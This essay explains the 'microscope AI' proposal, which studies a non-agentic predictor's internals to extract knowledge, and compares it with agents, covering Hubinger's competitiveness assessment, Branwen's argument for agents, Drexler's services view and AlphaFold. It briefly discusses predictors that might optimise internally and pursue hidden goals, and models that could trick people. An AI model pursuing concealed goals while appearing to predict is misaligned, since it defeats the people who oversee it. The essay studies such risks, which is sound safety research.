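# Microscope AI's Two Claims: Using Predictive Models Without Agents, and Reading Knowledge Out of Them

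## What microscope AI is and the two claims it joins

Microscope AI is a proposal for using machine learning to gain knowledge without building systems that act. A team trains a neural network to predict something, gives it no way to act, and then studies its internals to find out what it has learned about the world. People then use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The proposal comes from AI safety research, where much of the worry concerns agents, which are systems that choose actions over several steps to bring about a result, with little or no human decision between the steps. A predictive model only computes the likely value of something, such as tomorrow's temperature or the next word in a sentence, from the data it receives.

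The usual source for microscope AI is Evan Hubinger's blog post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI that developed ways to see what neural networks compute. Hubinger opens by warning that everything in the post is his own interpretation of what Olah believes. Olah replied that the post described his views pretty accurately, but he credited the term "microscope AI" to Nick Cammarata and much of the thinking behind it to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen.

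The post explains the idea with Google Translate. To translate well, the network has to learn a lot about how languages work, but people who type in a sentence see only the translation. The microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the network, so that a linguist could look up what it had learned without having a sentence to translate. Hubinger classes Google Translate itself as a tool or oracle, a non-agentic system that is useful for its outputs. A microscope is instead useful for its internals, meaning the network's weights and the intermediate values, or activations, that it computes between input and output. Olah had used a similar image in an earlier essay on visualising networks, which compares the network to a telescope. One learns something about the telescope, but "the really remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars."

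The proposal grew out of a complaint by Olah, who, according to Hubinger, thought the safety community had "just accepted that we have to build agents" despite the dangers, even though nobody has to build them. He conceded that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents. He hoped interpretability, meaning methods for finding out what a network represents and computes, would help with safety in four ways, and he ranked microscope AI last. His first was auditing, which means inspecting a system before release to see whether it has learned the wrong thing.

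The following year Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gave microscope AI a more definite form, in two steps:

1. Train a predictive model on data that people want to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that the model is not performing any optimisation.
2. Use interpretability tools to find out what the model learned about the data, and let that understanding guide human decisions.

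The 2019 post allowed the insights to feed into action "either with a human in the loop or in some automated way", but the later version drops the automated route. It also includes the check for optimisation in the proposal itself. Previously, that check would have counted as auditing, a separate use of the same tools.

Interpretability tools now have to check whether a model is optimising as well as extract knowledge from it. Optimising here means searching among possible outputs or plans for the one that best serves some goal. A predictor that did this internally might pursue a goal of its own while its predictions stayed accurate, so Hubinger wants people to halt if they detect it. He grants that whether anyone can separate optimising from predicting is an open question. The check is the smaller task in that it has a yes-or-no answer, while extracting knowledge has no natural end. But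 it may not be easier, because certifying that no part of the network optimises requires accounting for all of it, whereas a researcher can extract a single useful fact without understanding the rest. Success at either task is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### Two claims that can fail separately

Microscope AI depends on two claims. The non-agency claim is that powerful predictors can stay non-agentic and still be worth having. The extraction claim is that people can read knowledge about the world out of a predictor's internals.

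The non-agency claim requires that the model not become something that pursues goals, and that people find a system that takes no actions useful enough that they don't build an agent instead. Even a predictor that nobody can interpret could satisfy the claim for decades, as long as people kept deciding what to ask it and what to do with the answers.

The extraction claim assumes that trained neural networks contain implicit explanations, which people can extract and understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Explanatory View Hypothesis in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The hypothesis could be false if a network predicted well by using a vast number of small correlations, with no explanation to find. Even if networks do contain explanations, they could be too foreign for people to follow, and so of little help. Olah expected networks to become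 easier to read as they improved, because weak models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and fall back on confused ones. He had found the image classifier InceptionV1 more interpretable than the weaker AlexNet. Around human-level performance, he expected the trend to reverse as models moved on to concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien. This would be a problem for microscope AI, because the concepts most worth extracting are the ones people don't already have, and on Olah's guess those take the most effort to understand.

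Since neither claim implies the other, all four combinations are possible.

| | Nobody reads the internals | People read the internals |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is not an agent** | A tool or oracle, which people value for its answers | Microscope AI |
| **The system is an agent** | An agent that people know only by its behaviour | An agent that people also open up and study |

The lower right cell, which is easy to overlook, covers cases where researchers learn from the internals of a network that has acted. For example, they can take a program that learned a game by playing it, disconnect it from the board, and inspect its weights like those of any other network. Anything they learned this way would be evidence for the extraction claim but not for the non-agency claim.

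The upper left cell causes more confusion, because systems in it can be very useful to science without being microscope AI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is a clear example of a non-agentic predictor. Biologists choose the protein, the program returns a structure, and the biologists decide what to do next. But they value the structure, which is an output. A rough test is to imagine that the program printed nothing and people could only look inside it. A microscope would still serve its purpose, while AlphaFold as biologists ordinarily use it would lose nearly all its value. Hubinger's classification is consistent with this. He discusses protein folding under STEM AI, another of his eleven proposals, which would train a model purely on problems in science, engineering and mathematics and use its solutions.

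### How people read a network

Reading knowledge out of a network relies mainly on three kinds of tool, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a growers' cooperative trains a network to predict each orchard's apple harvest from a year of daily weather readings. Halfway through the network, each orchard's year of weather is represented as a list of 500 numbers, the activations at that layer.

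A researcher wants to know whether the network registers late frosts. She takes 2,000 past orchard-years, marks from the growers' diaries which of them had a frost after blossom, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to guess the mark from the 500 numbers alone. If the probe guesses well on orchard-years it did not train on, then information about frost is present at that layer, though the network might not use it to predict the harvest. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of things present in activations. They add that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from that presence. A probe also finds only what the researcher thought to label, which is a serious limit for a microscope.

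Looking at the 500 numbers one by one does not get round this, because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to untangle them. It is a second network, which rewrites the 500 numbers as, say, 4,000 new ones, called features, under the rule that only a few may be non-zero for any one orchard-year, and which then has to rebuild the original 500 from those few. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a standard form of the training objective. With x for the original activations, z for the features and x̂ for the reconstruction, training minimises

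‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises features for being active, and a larger λ pushes more of them to zero. Researchers hope that each feature will then represent one concept, since a dataset may span thousands of concepts while each item involves only a few. The autoencoder is trained without concept labels, so the researcher has to work out what each feature represents. For example, she sorts the orchard-years by how strongly feature 2,113 responds, sees that the top fifty all had unusually warm nights in the previous July, and names the feature accordingly. In language models, researchers have used the same procedure to find features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers.

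Sparse autoencoders have had a mixed record, and Peng and colleagues try to explain why. One evaluation they review used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used the autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. In another evaluation, simple prompting was better than an autoencoder at making a model bring up a chosen concept. In all of these tasks, the researcher names the concept in advance. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are strong instead at listing unknown concepts, which is what microscope AI requires. By "unknown" they mean only that the researcher could not have said beforehand which concept would answer the question, so the concept itself may be familiar.

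Attribution is a calculation of how much each input or internal feature contributed to a particular output. The crudest method is to change one feature and measure how the output changes. For example, if a researcher sets the warm-July feature to its average value for one orchard and the predicted harvest rises from eight tonnes to eleven, the feature's original value was lowering the prediction by three tonnes. Other methods estimate similar quantities without rerunning the network for every feature. All of these methods describe a feature's effect on the prediction, which may differ from the effect of warm July nights on apple trees. Warm nights might do nothing to the trees and merely be common in valleys with poor soil.

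### Three grades of extraction

Claims about what has been extracted from the model need grading because the model may not match the orchard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness as a measure of how well an explanation fits a model. An explanation can score highly on this measure and still be wrong about the world if the model is wrong.

The lowest grade is rediscovery, where researchers find that a model contains a concept people already had. The frost probe is an example, since growers already knew what frost does to blossom. Rediscovery shows that the tools can pick up real structure and is a sensible way to test them, but it doesn't teach people anything new about apples.

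A new finding is a claim about the world that people did not have before and that passes a test outside the model. "Warm nights in July reduce the next year's crop" would qualify if growers warmed some trees on July nights and not others, and the warmed trees bore less the next year. Until somebody runs that test, the claim is a hypothesis, though it may be a useful one.

A full explanation is a compact account that can replace the model. If the researcher could write down a short formula in frost, July temperature and spring rain that predicted harvests as well as the network for years not used to build either one, the cooperative could delete the network. Olah's stated ambition was close to this. He imagined something like reverse compilation, which would turn a network into code that is faithful to the model and that people can understand. The code would be complete and in principle readable,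 but it might not be compact, since he allowed that it could be as long as the entire Linux kernel.

### What the term has come to mean

Since 2020 the two halves of the proposal have become more separate. Most safety work on model internals is now called mechanistic interpretability, which studies the mechanisms inside a network in relation to its behaviour. This work mainly seeks to understand the model itself. Barez and colleagues describe the aim as "evaluating, predicting, and controlling behaviour", and the safety applications they examine are knowledge editing, steering and monitoring. None of the chapter or section headings in their fifteen-chapter survey is about learning facts about the world from a model.

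"Microscope AI" has become a label for knowledge discovery. By 2025, researchers setting out the open problems of mechanistic interpretability were listing it under its own heading, separate from work on predicting what AI systems will do. In this usage, any project that reads knowledge out of a model qualifies, even if nobody intends the model to replace an agent. Peng and colleagues make the same distinction without using the term, separating the use of sparse autoencoders for auditing and safety from their use for discovery in the social and health sciences. *Glyph* (2026), which presents an interpretability engine for scientific discovery from clinical data, is a recent example of the discovery side. Its developers looked for features in radiology reports that were statistically associated with later disease, then tested whether each feature had a meaning that could be put into words.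 For 88.6% of them it did, by a threshold of 75% accuracy in a discrimination test, and most of the interpretations held up at two outside sites (76.6% and 86.7%). The developers had expected a high rate because the reports already describe clinical findings in words. These figures show that the features have stable names, but not whether any of them amounts to a new finding about disease.

IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Anthropic describes its method for tracing activations through a language model as an "AI microscope". That microscope is used to examine the model, whereas in Olah's proposal the model itself is the lens.

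With the shift towards discovery, a success can support the extraction claim without showing that anyone would use microscope AI instead of an agent. If a hospital team reads a new risk factor out of a predictive model, that is evidence that knowledge can be extracted, but most such projects were never going to use an agent.

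## What the 2020 competitiveness assessment objected to

In his 2020 overview, Hubinger judged every proposal on four points. Two concern safety: whether people would like a system that really pursued its training objective, and whether training produces such a system. The other two concern competitiveness, which affects whether anyone would choose a microscope over an agent. He considered competitiveness as necessary as safety, because a proposal to do nothing would be quite safe but would change nothing.

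A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could produce the AI that way without losing its lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished AI would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger had one doubt about microscope AI on each count, and each doubt concerns a different half of the proposal.

### The cost of getting the knowledge out

Most of the eleven proposals produce a trained model, but a microscope produces knowledge that people extract from one. Hubinger therefore considers both training the predictor and extracting what it has learned when he assesses how competitive the proposal is to train. He thinks powerful predictors will probably be competitive to train, and points to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. How competitive extraction will be "remains to be seen", he writes, and depends on how good the interpretability tools are.

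This doubt applies to the extraction claim, but it is more about how long extraction takes than whether it is possible. A team might read everything in its network and still lose its lead because the reading took five years, while a rival that had trained the same predictor could have been using its answers from the first day.

Hubinger also leaves out a problem here that resembles one he raises against imitative amplification, another of the eleven proposals. Imitative amplification trains a model to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help. He warns that it would be uncompetitive if its models rarely passed an inspection for dangerous behaviour. Microscope AI also requires an inspection, in which the team checks the model for optimisation and has to halt if it fails. If large predictors often failed, a team might have to run training several times to get one usable microscope.

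Some readers of the overview's blog version questioned whether the two kinds of competitiveness were distinct, since spending more on training usually buys better performance. One commenter replied that performance eventually flattens out in most training setups, citing the playing strength of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games. Another added that a team pays for training once, whereas a weak product is a recurring cost. The distinction is easy to defend for microscope AI, because no amount of spending on extraction would enable it to drive a lorry. The point about paying once fits it less well, since people would have to study each new predictor afresh.

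### What understanding alone could do

Hubinger's 2020 assessment calls performance competitiveness "perhaps the biggest question mark regarding microscope AI", because the proposal gives up agents that take actions in the world. He asks whether "enhanced human understanding alone—without AI agents—is sufficient" for the economic uses that would otherwise call for highly agentic AI. This question would remain even if people could extract knowledge from networks perfectly. It assumes that extraction works, since otherwise there would be no enhanced understanding to compare with an agent.

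His answer depends on the job. Microscopes are at a disadvantage in work that needs very fine motor control, and in low-level decision-making at volumes that make hiring people too expensive. For example, a company that routes ten million parcels a day cannot pay someone to think about each one, however well that person understands logistics.

Microscope AI is more competitive for high-level decisions, such as Hubinger's examples of automating chief executives and doing AI research. When decisions are few and important, keeping a human in the loop adds little cost, so improving that person's understanding might be enough. There may even be a market premium on human decision-makers, perhaps because other people find it easier to negotiate with them. AI research seems the weaker example, since much of it is writing code and running experiments, which involve a lot of low-level work.

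He also suggests that microscopes could give people the knowledge to build other systems safely, which could then do the motor tasks and low-value decisions. Microscope AI would then be a useful stage in development, but people would still need the later systems, some of which might be agents.

#### Without agents, or without answers too?

The word "alone" in Hubinger's question could also be read more broadly. A microscope team gives up agents and also stops relying on the model's outputs. On this reading, he doubted that understanding could replace either the model's answers or agents.

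Most of the wording goes against the rival reading. The phrase between the dashes explains "alone" as "without AI agents", and the preceding sentence gives the absence of agents as the reason for the doubt. Hubinger never mentions the model's predictions in the passage. But his point about cheap decisions gives the rival reading some support. He contrasts microscope AI with amplification, a scheme for answering questions, and an amplified model provides a cheap answer that someone can use, which a microscope does not.

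For example, suppose a bank screens a million card payments a day for fraud. A classifier gives each payment a score, and a fixed rule blocks those above a threshold. The system does not plan over several steps, so it would be hard to call it an agent. Microscope AI still could not do the job, because a person would have to apply the extracted knowledge to a million payments a day.

The doubt about performance is mainly about doing without agents, and to a lesser extent about doing without the predictor's outputs. People can address the lesser concern by using the predictor's answers as well as studying its internals. The model would then serve as both a tool and a microscope without being an agent.

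### Protein folding came under STEM AI

Hubinger separately assessed a proposal in which people use a model's outputs, called STEM AI. It is meant to avoid the dangers of modelling humans, while microscope AI is meant to avoid those of building agents. A system that has only worked on abstract technical problems should be much less able to trick people than one with a detailed picture of how they behave. For STEM AI, Hubinger would either prevent all internal optimisation, as in microscope AI, or make sure that any optimisation is myopic, meaning that the model judges an output by a fixed standard and ignores its later consequences.

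Performance is again "one of the biggest sticking points", this time because a model confined to technical problems can do only technical jobs. He still thinks that solving problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology could produce "huge economic boons", possibly larger than those from any other form of advanced AI, and he mentions cures for major illnesses. If someone wants advanced AI for these benefits, he thinks STEM AI might be a perfectly acceptable substitute.

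His main reservation was that STEM AI could not help make later systems safe, because that work involves thinking about people. The world might then have much more powerful technology and no better idea of how to control the next AI. One reader also suggested that valuable science may itself require a human perspective, in which case a STEM AI would either model humans after all or be poor at science.

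In 2020 Hubinger already expected solutions to protein folding to be worth a lot, so the usefulness of AlphaFold's predicted structures is consistent with his assessment. But it can't settle his "biggest question mark", which was about what people could do with understanding. Settling that would require a case where people extracted knowledge from a model's internals and used it to do a job they would otherwise have wanted an agent to do.

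AlphaFold is better evidence on a broader, older worry that agents will outcompete any system that leaves the decisions to people.

### Olah's concession and the economic case for agents

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* had already raised this worry in 2019, as the "obvious question" of whether microscope AI "could ever be anything but hopelessly uncompetitive". It records that Olah conceded most of the point, citing *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen that he mostly agreed with.

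The essay criticizes tool AI, in which people approve and carry out every action. One of Branwen's examples is a network that classifies chemical structures as useful or useless drugs, and doctors then run the trials. His argument applies to AlphaFold as directly as to anything. Olah extended it to microscope AI. That seems fair on speed, since microscope AI puts even more human work between the model and the action.

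Branwen takes his picture of a tool from Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that tools should be the default expectation for advanced AI. On Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating the action that would score highest on some measure. The tool then displays the result, as Google Maps displays a route, while the agent carries the action out. Karnofsky wanted to show that this dangerous second step is optional. But if that step is the only difference, people can easily add it, and Branwen's economic argument gives reasons why they would.

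He begins with speed. Amdahl's law limits how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If people account for a share *h* of the total time, then speeding up everything else can multiply the overall speed by at most

1 / *h*

In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed.

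The human's share of the total time also grows as the machine gets faster. Suppose a program takes nine hours to produce an analysis and a person takes one hour to check it. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If the program becomes a hundred times faster, it takes about five and a half minutes, and the person's hour is over 90% of the total. Removing the person then makes the whole process about twelve times faster. Branwen concludes that replacing the human may eventually be worthwhile even if the replacement is worse in many other respects.

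Branwen also argues that human involvement can lower the quality of decisions. His best example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players below grandmaster level left most of the play to the programs and chose among the moves they suggested. Branwen says that from around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who supervise a good system also lose the skill to correct it, just as drivers who follow satellite navigation lose the skill to find their own way.

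Finally, Branwen argues that people want results and accept advice only as a substitute. Google Maps users, for example, would rather arrive without having to drive than get directions. He concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

The argument from speed applies more strongly to microscopes than to tools, because understanding a network takes longer than checking its answer. It is less clear how the argument from quality applies, because a microscope user is supposed to learn the reasons behind an answer and so become a better judge, whereas a chess player who picks from a program's list may never find out why a move is good. If extraction worked well enough, it might be worth keeping a human in the loop for longer.

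Comments on the 2020 overview also tended to raise doubts about the human role. One reader objected that a chess program that had to wait for human feedback on each move could not compete with AlphaZero, which learned without any. The objection applied to many of the eleven proposals, and it concerned feedback during training more than decisions afterwards. Another reader's summary of microscope AI assumed that extraction would succeed and listed the benefits.

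### Whether agents also learn more

Branwen puts more weight on a second argument, that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as more useful. If he is right, a non-agentic predictor would be a worse model to inspect, because it would contain less knowledge.

Branwen starts with what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool. Its options therefore include all of the tool's, so its best choice is never worse than the tool's, and is better wherever actions help. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to make up for the losses. He also grants that someone could accept all this and still think agents and tools are equally intelligent.

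The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but it doesn't show which one a team with a fixed budget would end up with. The real support comes from his many examples of how making choices helps a network learn, which he sorts by where the choice occurs.

| Where the choice occurs | Example | Does the finished model have to act in the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Within a single computation | Attention, which concentrates on the most relevant parts of the input | No |
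| During training | Selecting which examples to learn from next, and how large a correction to make | No |
| In gathering data | Active learning, which requests labels for the most informative examples | No, though someone has to supply the labels |
| In designing the network | Automated search for a better architecture | No |
| In an environment | Self-play in a game, or experiments that adapt to earlier results | No, but it has to act while it learns |

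The gains can be large. In a toy problem Branwen takes from the active learning literature, the number of examples needed to reach an error rate of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Suppose a botanist wants to find the temperature above which a seedling dies, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing temperatures at random would take on the order of a thousand seedlings. If she always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, she needs only ten, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024.

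Branwen's example for the last row of the table is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the next move in records of human games, which is a tool's task. It then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength and let it explore positions that never appeared in the human records. Branwen gives two reasons why acting helps so much here. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their play have large gaps. And random actions almost never succeed at tasks that need a long run of correct steps. A dataset of random robot-arm movements might contain no successful grips, so a tool would have nothing to learn from. An agent can try its best sequence, observe the result and improve on it.

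He admits that systems with all these choices are harder to build and can need far more computation to train, but he still expects them to win in the long run.

Much of this argument uses "action" in a very broad sense. Attention improved machine translation, but a translation network with attention still only translates. A microscope team could adopt everything in the first four rows without letting the model make any decisions about the world. Only the last row involves an agent in the usual sense.

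That row is still a serious problem for microscope AI, and Hubinger's doubt about performance does not cover it. If the networks that contain the most knowledge are the ones that learned by acting, a team can either study a predictor that contains less or train an agent and study that. Training an agent could preserve the extraction claim, but it would abandon non-agency during training. This probably matters less in fields where good records already exist, or where people can run the informative experiments themselves and give the results to a predictor.

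### Drexler's reply

A footnote in the 2019 post about people who see agents as the shortest path to AGI names one notable exception, the researcher Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes that advanced AI will take the form of a growing collection of services, and argues that general agents capable of rewriting themselves would "offer no compelling value".

His argument starts from what people want AI to do, such as drive a car, design a spacecraft or prove a theorem. No single service needs every ability. Meeting new demands requires developing new services, and AI can increasingly automate that work too. Once people have a service that develops other services, a single agent with every ability would add nothing that the collection of services lacked, and it would be harder to build and control.

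Drexler's AI services include agents with bounded tasks, such as self-driving cars. Branwen lists Drexler's report as further reading and describes it as arguing that narrow tool AI will win out economically, which makes their positions sound further apart than they are.

They also agree about speed. Drexler expects competition to give machines control of what he calls tactical actions, such as missile defence and financial trading. He makes an exception for strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, there is more time, and the criteria may be ambiguous. There, "if AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options", and people can choose among them. A leader in a hurry could pick one by instinct. People can also approve a strategy in advance that allows an immediate response, as American planners have done with nuclear weapons. Hubinger's 2020 exceptions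 divide the work in much the same place, with motor control and low-value decisions on one side and the work of chief executives on the other.

Advanced chess is the hardest case for Drexler because it has a person choose from a list of excellent options, an arrangement that, according to Branwen, stopped helping. Drexler's best answer is that some choices have ambiguous criteria. Chess has a fixed aim, so the human doesn't help decide what counts as a good result. A government has to weigh costs, benefits and risks that may have no common measure, and its choice gives the system information about what people want. Drexler makes a similar point about engineering design, where he thinks human oversight adds value because finding out what people want is part of the task. The disagreement is therefore about how much valuable work resembles chess, with an aim that people can state once and a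 result they can score.

None of this requires anyone to read a network. Drexler thinks deep-learning systems may well remain opaque, and he lists ways to constrain them that "can be effective without insights into their internal representations", such as limiting the information a system receives, the size of the model and what it retains between tasks. He therefore defends something close to the non-agency claim, though he allows for bounded agents, and he doesn't use the extraction claim. Olah, by contrast, believed that people could come to understand networks thoroughly but doubted that microscopes could compete.

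*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post written after several conversations with Drexler and published the same month as his report, calls his ideas important but is sceptical of many of his conclusions. Drexler concedes that advanced services would make general agents easier to build. He thinks people will probably build them unless someone actively prevents it, because so many people dream of doing so. In that case, showing that general agents offer no compelling value would not be enough to stop people from building them.

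The economic question is still open. RAND, the American policy research organisation, has modelled two extreme scenarios, one where AI is restricted to assisting people and one where agents can do tasks at least as well as people and copy themselves. Like Branwen's, this comparison is between tools and agents. It doesn't show how a microscope would compare with a tool, which is what matters to anyone who has already decided not to build an agent.

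### When microscopes might survive anyway

Olah mostly accepted that agents would be more competitive by default, so he looked for circumstances in which they might not be. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* mentions much better interpretability tools, a machine learning field with different priorities, and a leading coalition with time to spare.

Better tools would make knowledge easier to extract, which would directly address the doubt about training competitiveness. They would help less with the doubt about performance competitiveness, because a microscope AI still would not take actions, even if people could read it quickly.

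Olah wanted a more ambitious change in the field, from rewarding trial and error on benchmarks to making progress by understanding models. A large part of the new field would only catalogue what networks had learned, which Hubinger's footnote describes as effectively microscope use. The obstacle was that researchers got jobs by publishing papers that beat the previous best score. Olah founded a journal, *Distill*, to give formal credit for explaining and visualising models. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who had experience tracing circuits and pathways in living things.

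The coalition could make a difference even if the field did not change. If the largest group of AI developers had very good interpretability tools and a strong lead over the next largest, it might be able to keep using microscopes for quite some time. That might be long enough to work out how to make agents safe, or to gain a decisive strategic advantage by other means. The lead would let the group work more slowly until the next group caught up, but it would not make microscopes competitive.

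## AlphaFold in use: predictions without an agent

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, is probably the best-known example of a very useful model that takes no actions. Proteins are chains of amino acids that carry out many of the functions of living cells. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, but working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. Researchers had determined the structures of around 100,000 distinct proteins, out of billions of known sequences, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021).

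### From a sequence to an experiment

Suppose a biologist is studying a fungus that infects wheat. She suspects that one of its proteins helps the fungus get into the leaf, but nobody knows the protein's structure. She enters its sequence into AlphaFold 2 as a string of 384 letters, one for each amino acid.

Ordinary search software first looks through databases for related sequences from other organisms. The largest database that Jumper and colleagues used covers about 2.2 billion sequences. The software lines up the matches in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the protein. Columns that change together suggest positions that are close together in the folded protein, because when two positions touch, a mutation at one often survives only alongside a matching mutation at the other. The software also fetches experimentally determined structures of a few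 similar proteins, if any exist.

The neural network takes all this as input. It keeps one array for the table of related sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions, which is 384 × 384, or 147,456, entries for this protein. Forty-eight blocks update the two arrays, using information from each to update the other. Because the protein is a single solid object, the pairs have to be consistent with one another. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. The network therefore updates each pair partly from the triangles it forms with other positions. A final module starts with all 384 amino acids at the same point and moves and rotates them, step by step, into a folded chain. The network runs four times, and each run after the first takes the previous result as part of its input.

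AlphaFold outputs coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen, with a confidence score for each amino acid. The score runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how well the predicted distances around that amino acid will match those in the real protein. Jumper and colleagues compared the scores with actual accuracy on 10,795 protein chains whose structures were released after the training data cut-off, and found a correlation of 0.76. For a protein of this length, one run of the model takes about a minute on a single graphics processor, not counting the database search.

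The biologist checks AlphaFold's confidence scores before she looks at the predicted shape. The scores are high in the core and low in a loop at one end, so she ignores the loop. She notices a pocket in the core like those in enzymes that digest plant cell walls. She changes two amino acids that line the pocket, grows the altered fungus, and checks whether it still infects wheat. AlphaFold predicted the shape and estimated how reliable the prediction was, but the biologist chose the protein, decided that the pocket was worth a season's work, and will have to decide what to do next if the altered fungus infects the wheat as usual.

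### Why AlphaFold is not an agent

AlphaFold 2 maps an input to an output. It has no actions to choose from, so it can't order a reagent, look up a different protein or ask the biologist for more data. Its weights stay the same while people use it, and it keeps no memory of earlier queries, so it can't pursue a goal from one query to the next.

Its training gave it little opportunity to acquire goals concerning people. DeepMind trained it on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and on structures that an earlier version of the network had predicted. The main training objective compares the network's output with the structure in the training data by lining them up on each amino acid in turn. If *d*ₖᵢ is the distance between the two positions of atom *i* when the structures are lined up on amino acid *k*, then, leaving out constants, training minimises the average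 over all *k* and *i* of

min(*d*ₖᵢ, *c*)

The cap *c* prevents a few very large errors from dominating. Every term concerns the positions of atoms in one protein. The calculation doesn't include what a biologist later does with the structure, so training can't favour predictions that influence her.

AlphaFold does involve optimisation, however. After the network has finished, a conventional program adjusts the atoms to lower their physical energy. DeepMind also ran five trained versions of the network and kept the structure with the best confidence score. Both steps optimise a criterion that people wrote down, but they select only the shape of a molecule.

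The network itself is a harder case because Jumper and colleagues describe it as searching. On one difficult viral protein, it rearranged parts of the structure through many layers before settling on an answer. Under Hubinger's 2020 version of microscope AI, people would halt if they detected optimisation inside a predictor. That rule, applied strictly, might have stopped AlphaFold, although it isn't clear whether he meant it to cover this kind of gradual refinement. In practice, biologists trust AlphaFold because its answers match experiments. Its narrow task and training objective are the reasons for thinking it has no goals of its own, and nobody needed to certify its internals to make that argument.

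### How useful AlphaFold has been

The clearest evidence of AlphaFold's accuracy comes from CASP, a competition in which teams predict structures that experimenters have determined but not yet released. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences and for proteins that get their shape mostly from contact with other proteins.

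CASP measures accuracy, not usefulness. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind post marking five years of the system, reports that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries have used the free database of predictions. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show what the researchers did with the structures. One biologist, who used AlphaFold to study how sperm binds to eggs, says "We use it for every project" in Semafor's *Google's biology tool 'revolutionized science'* (2025).

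The Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group, has made the most thorough attempt to measure AlphaFold 2's effects. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) analysed 5 million academic publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. They traced the papers that cited three core AlphaFold 2 papers, directly or through other papers. They then compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with a baseline of ordinary structural biology, and did the same for other leading methods of the period, including rival AI predictors and non-AI methods.

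Researchers who adopt a new tool may already differ from those who don't. To reduce this problem, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their characteristics before adoption and used regressions to control for stable differences between researchers.

| Outcome | Association with AlphaFold 2 | Other leading methods |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental structures submitted | 45% to 49% more | Smaller increases |
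| Publications per researcher | 2.5% more | Mostly similar |
| Publications per laboratory | 5.1% more, of marginal statistical significance | Mostly similar |
| Citations per paper | 28.9% more | Similar |
| Chance that a clinical article cites the paper | About double | Just over half that increase, for AI and protein prediction methods |
| Clinical citations per researcher | No detectable change | No detectable change |

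The structures in the first row are experimental results, so AlphaFold 2 seems to accompany more laboratory work rather than replace it. These structures also tended to be less like known ones, though their resolution tended to be lower. A plausible explanation for the increase in laboratory work is that an X-ray experiment on a crystallised protein records only part of the information needed to reconstruct its structure, and a roughly correct model helps to supply the rest. Jumper and colleagues note that experimenters were already using AlphaFold's predictions this way.

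But a researcher who can solve more structures doesn't necessarily write many more papers. Under Amdahl's law, which Branwen applied to human overseers, output would rise 2.5% if AlphaFold eliminated a task that took up about 2.4% of the work. This is only an illustration, because many people who cite AlphaFold have never used it much.

These are associations, and matching can't prove cause and effect. For example, two laboratories might have the same record up to 2021, after which one buys a better electron microscope, solves more structures and starts citing AlphaFold 2, as most of its field does. The analysis would link the increase to AlphaFold because the laboratories' earlier records matched, even though the microscope caused it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in resources or strategy, and that citations probably overstate how intensively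 people use the tool.

Comparing AlphaFold 2 with other new methods helps somewhat to separate the tool's effect from the effect of who adopts it. If ambitious researchers adopted whatever was new and would have done well anyway, the other new methods should look about as good as AlphaFold 2. They do for publications, so the 2.5% may be largely due to who adopts new methods. But AlphaFold 2 is ahead for experimental structures, which is harder to explain that way, so the findings on structures are better evidence that the tool itself made a difference.

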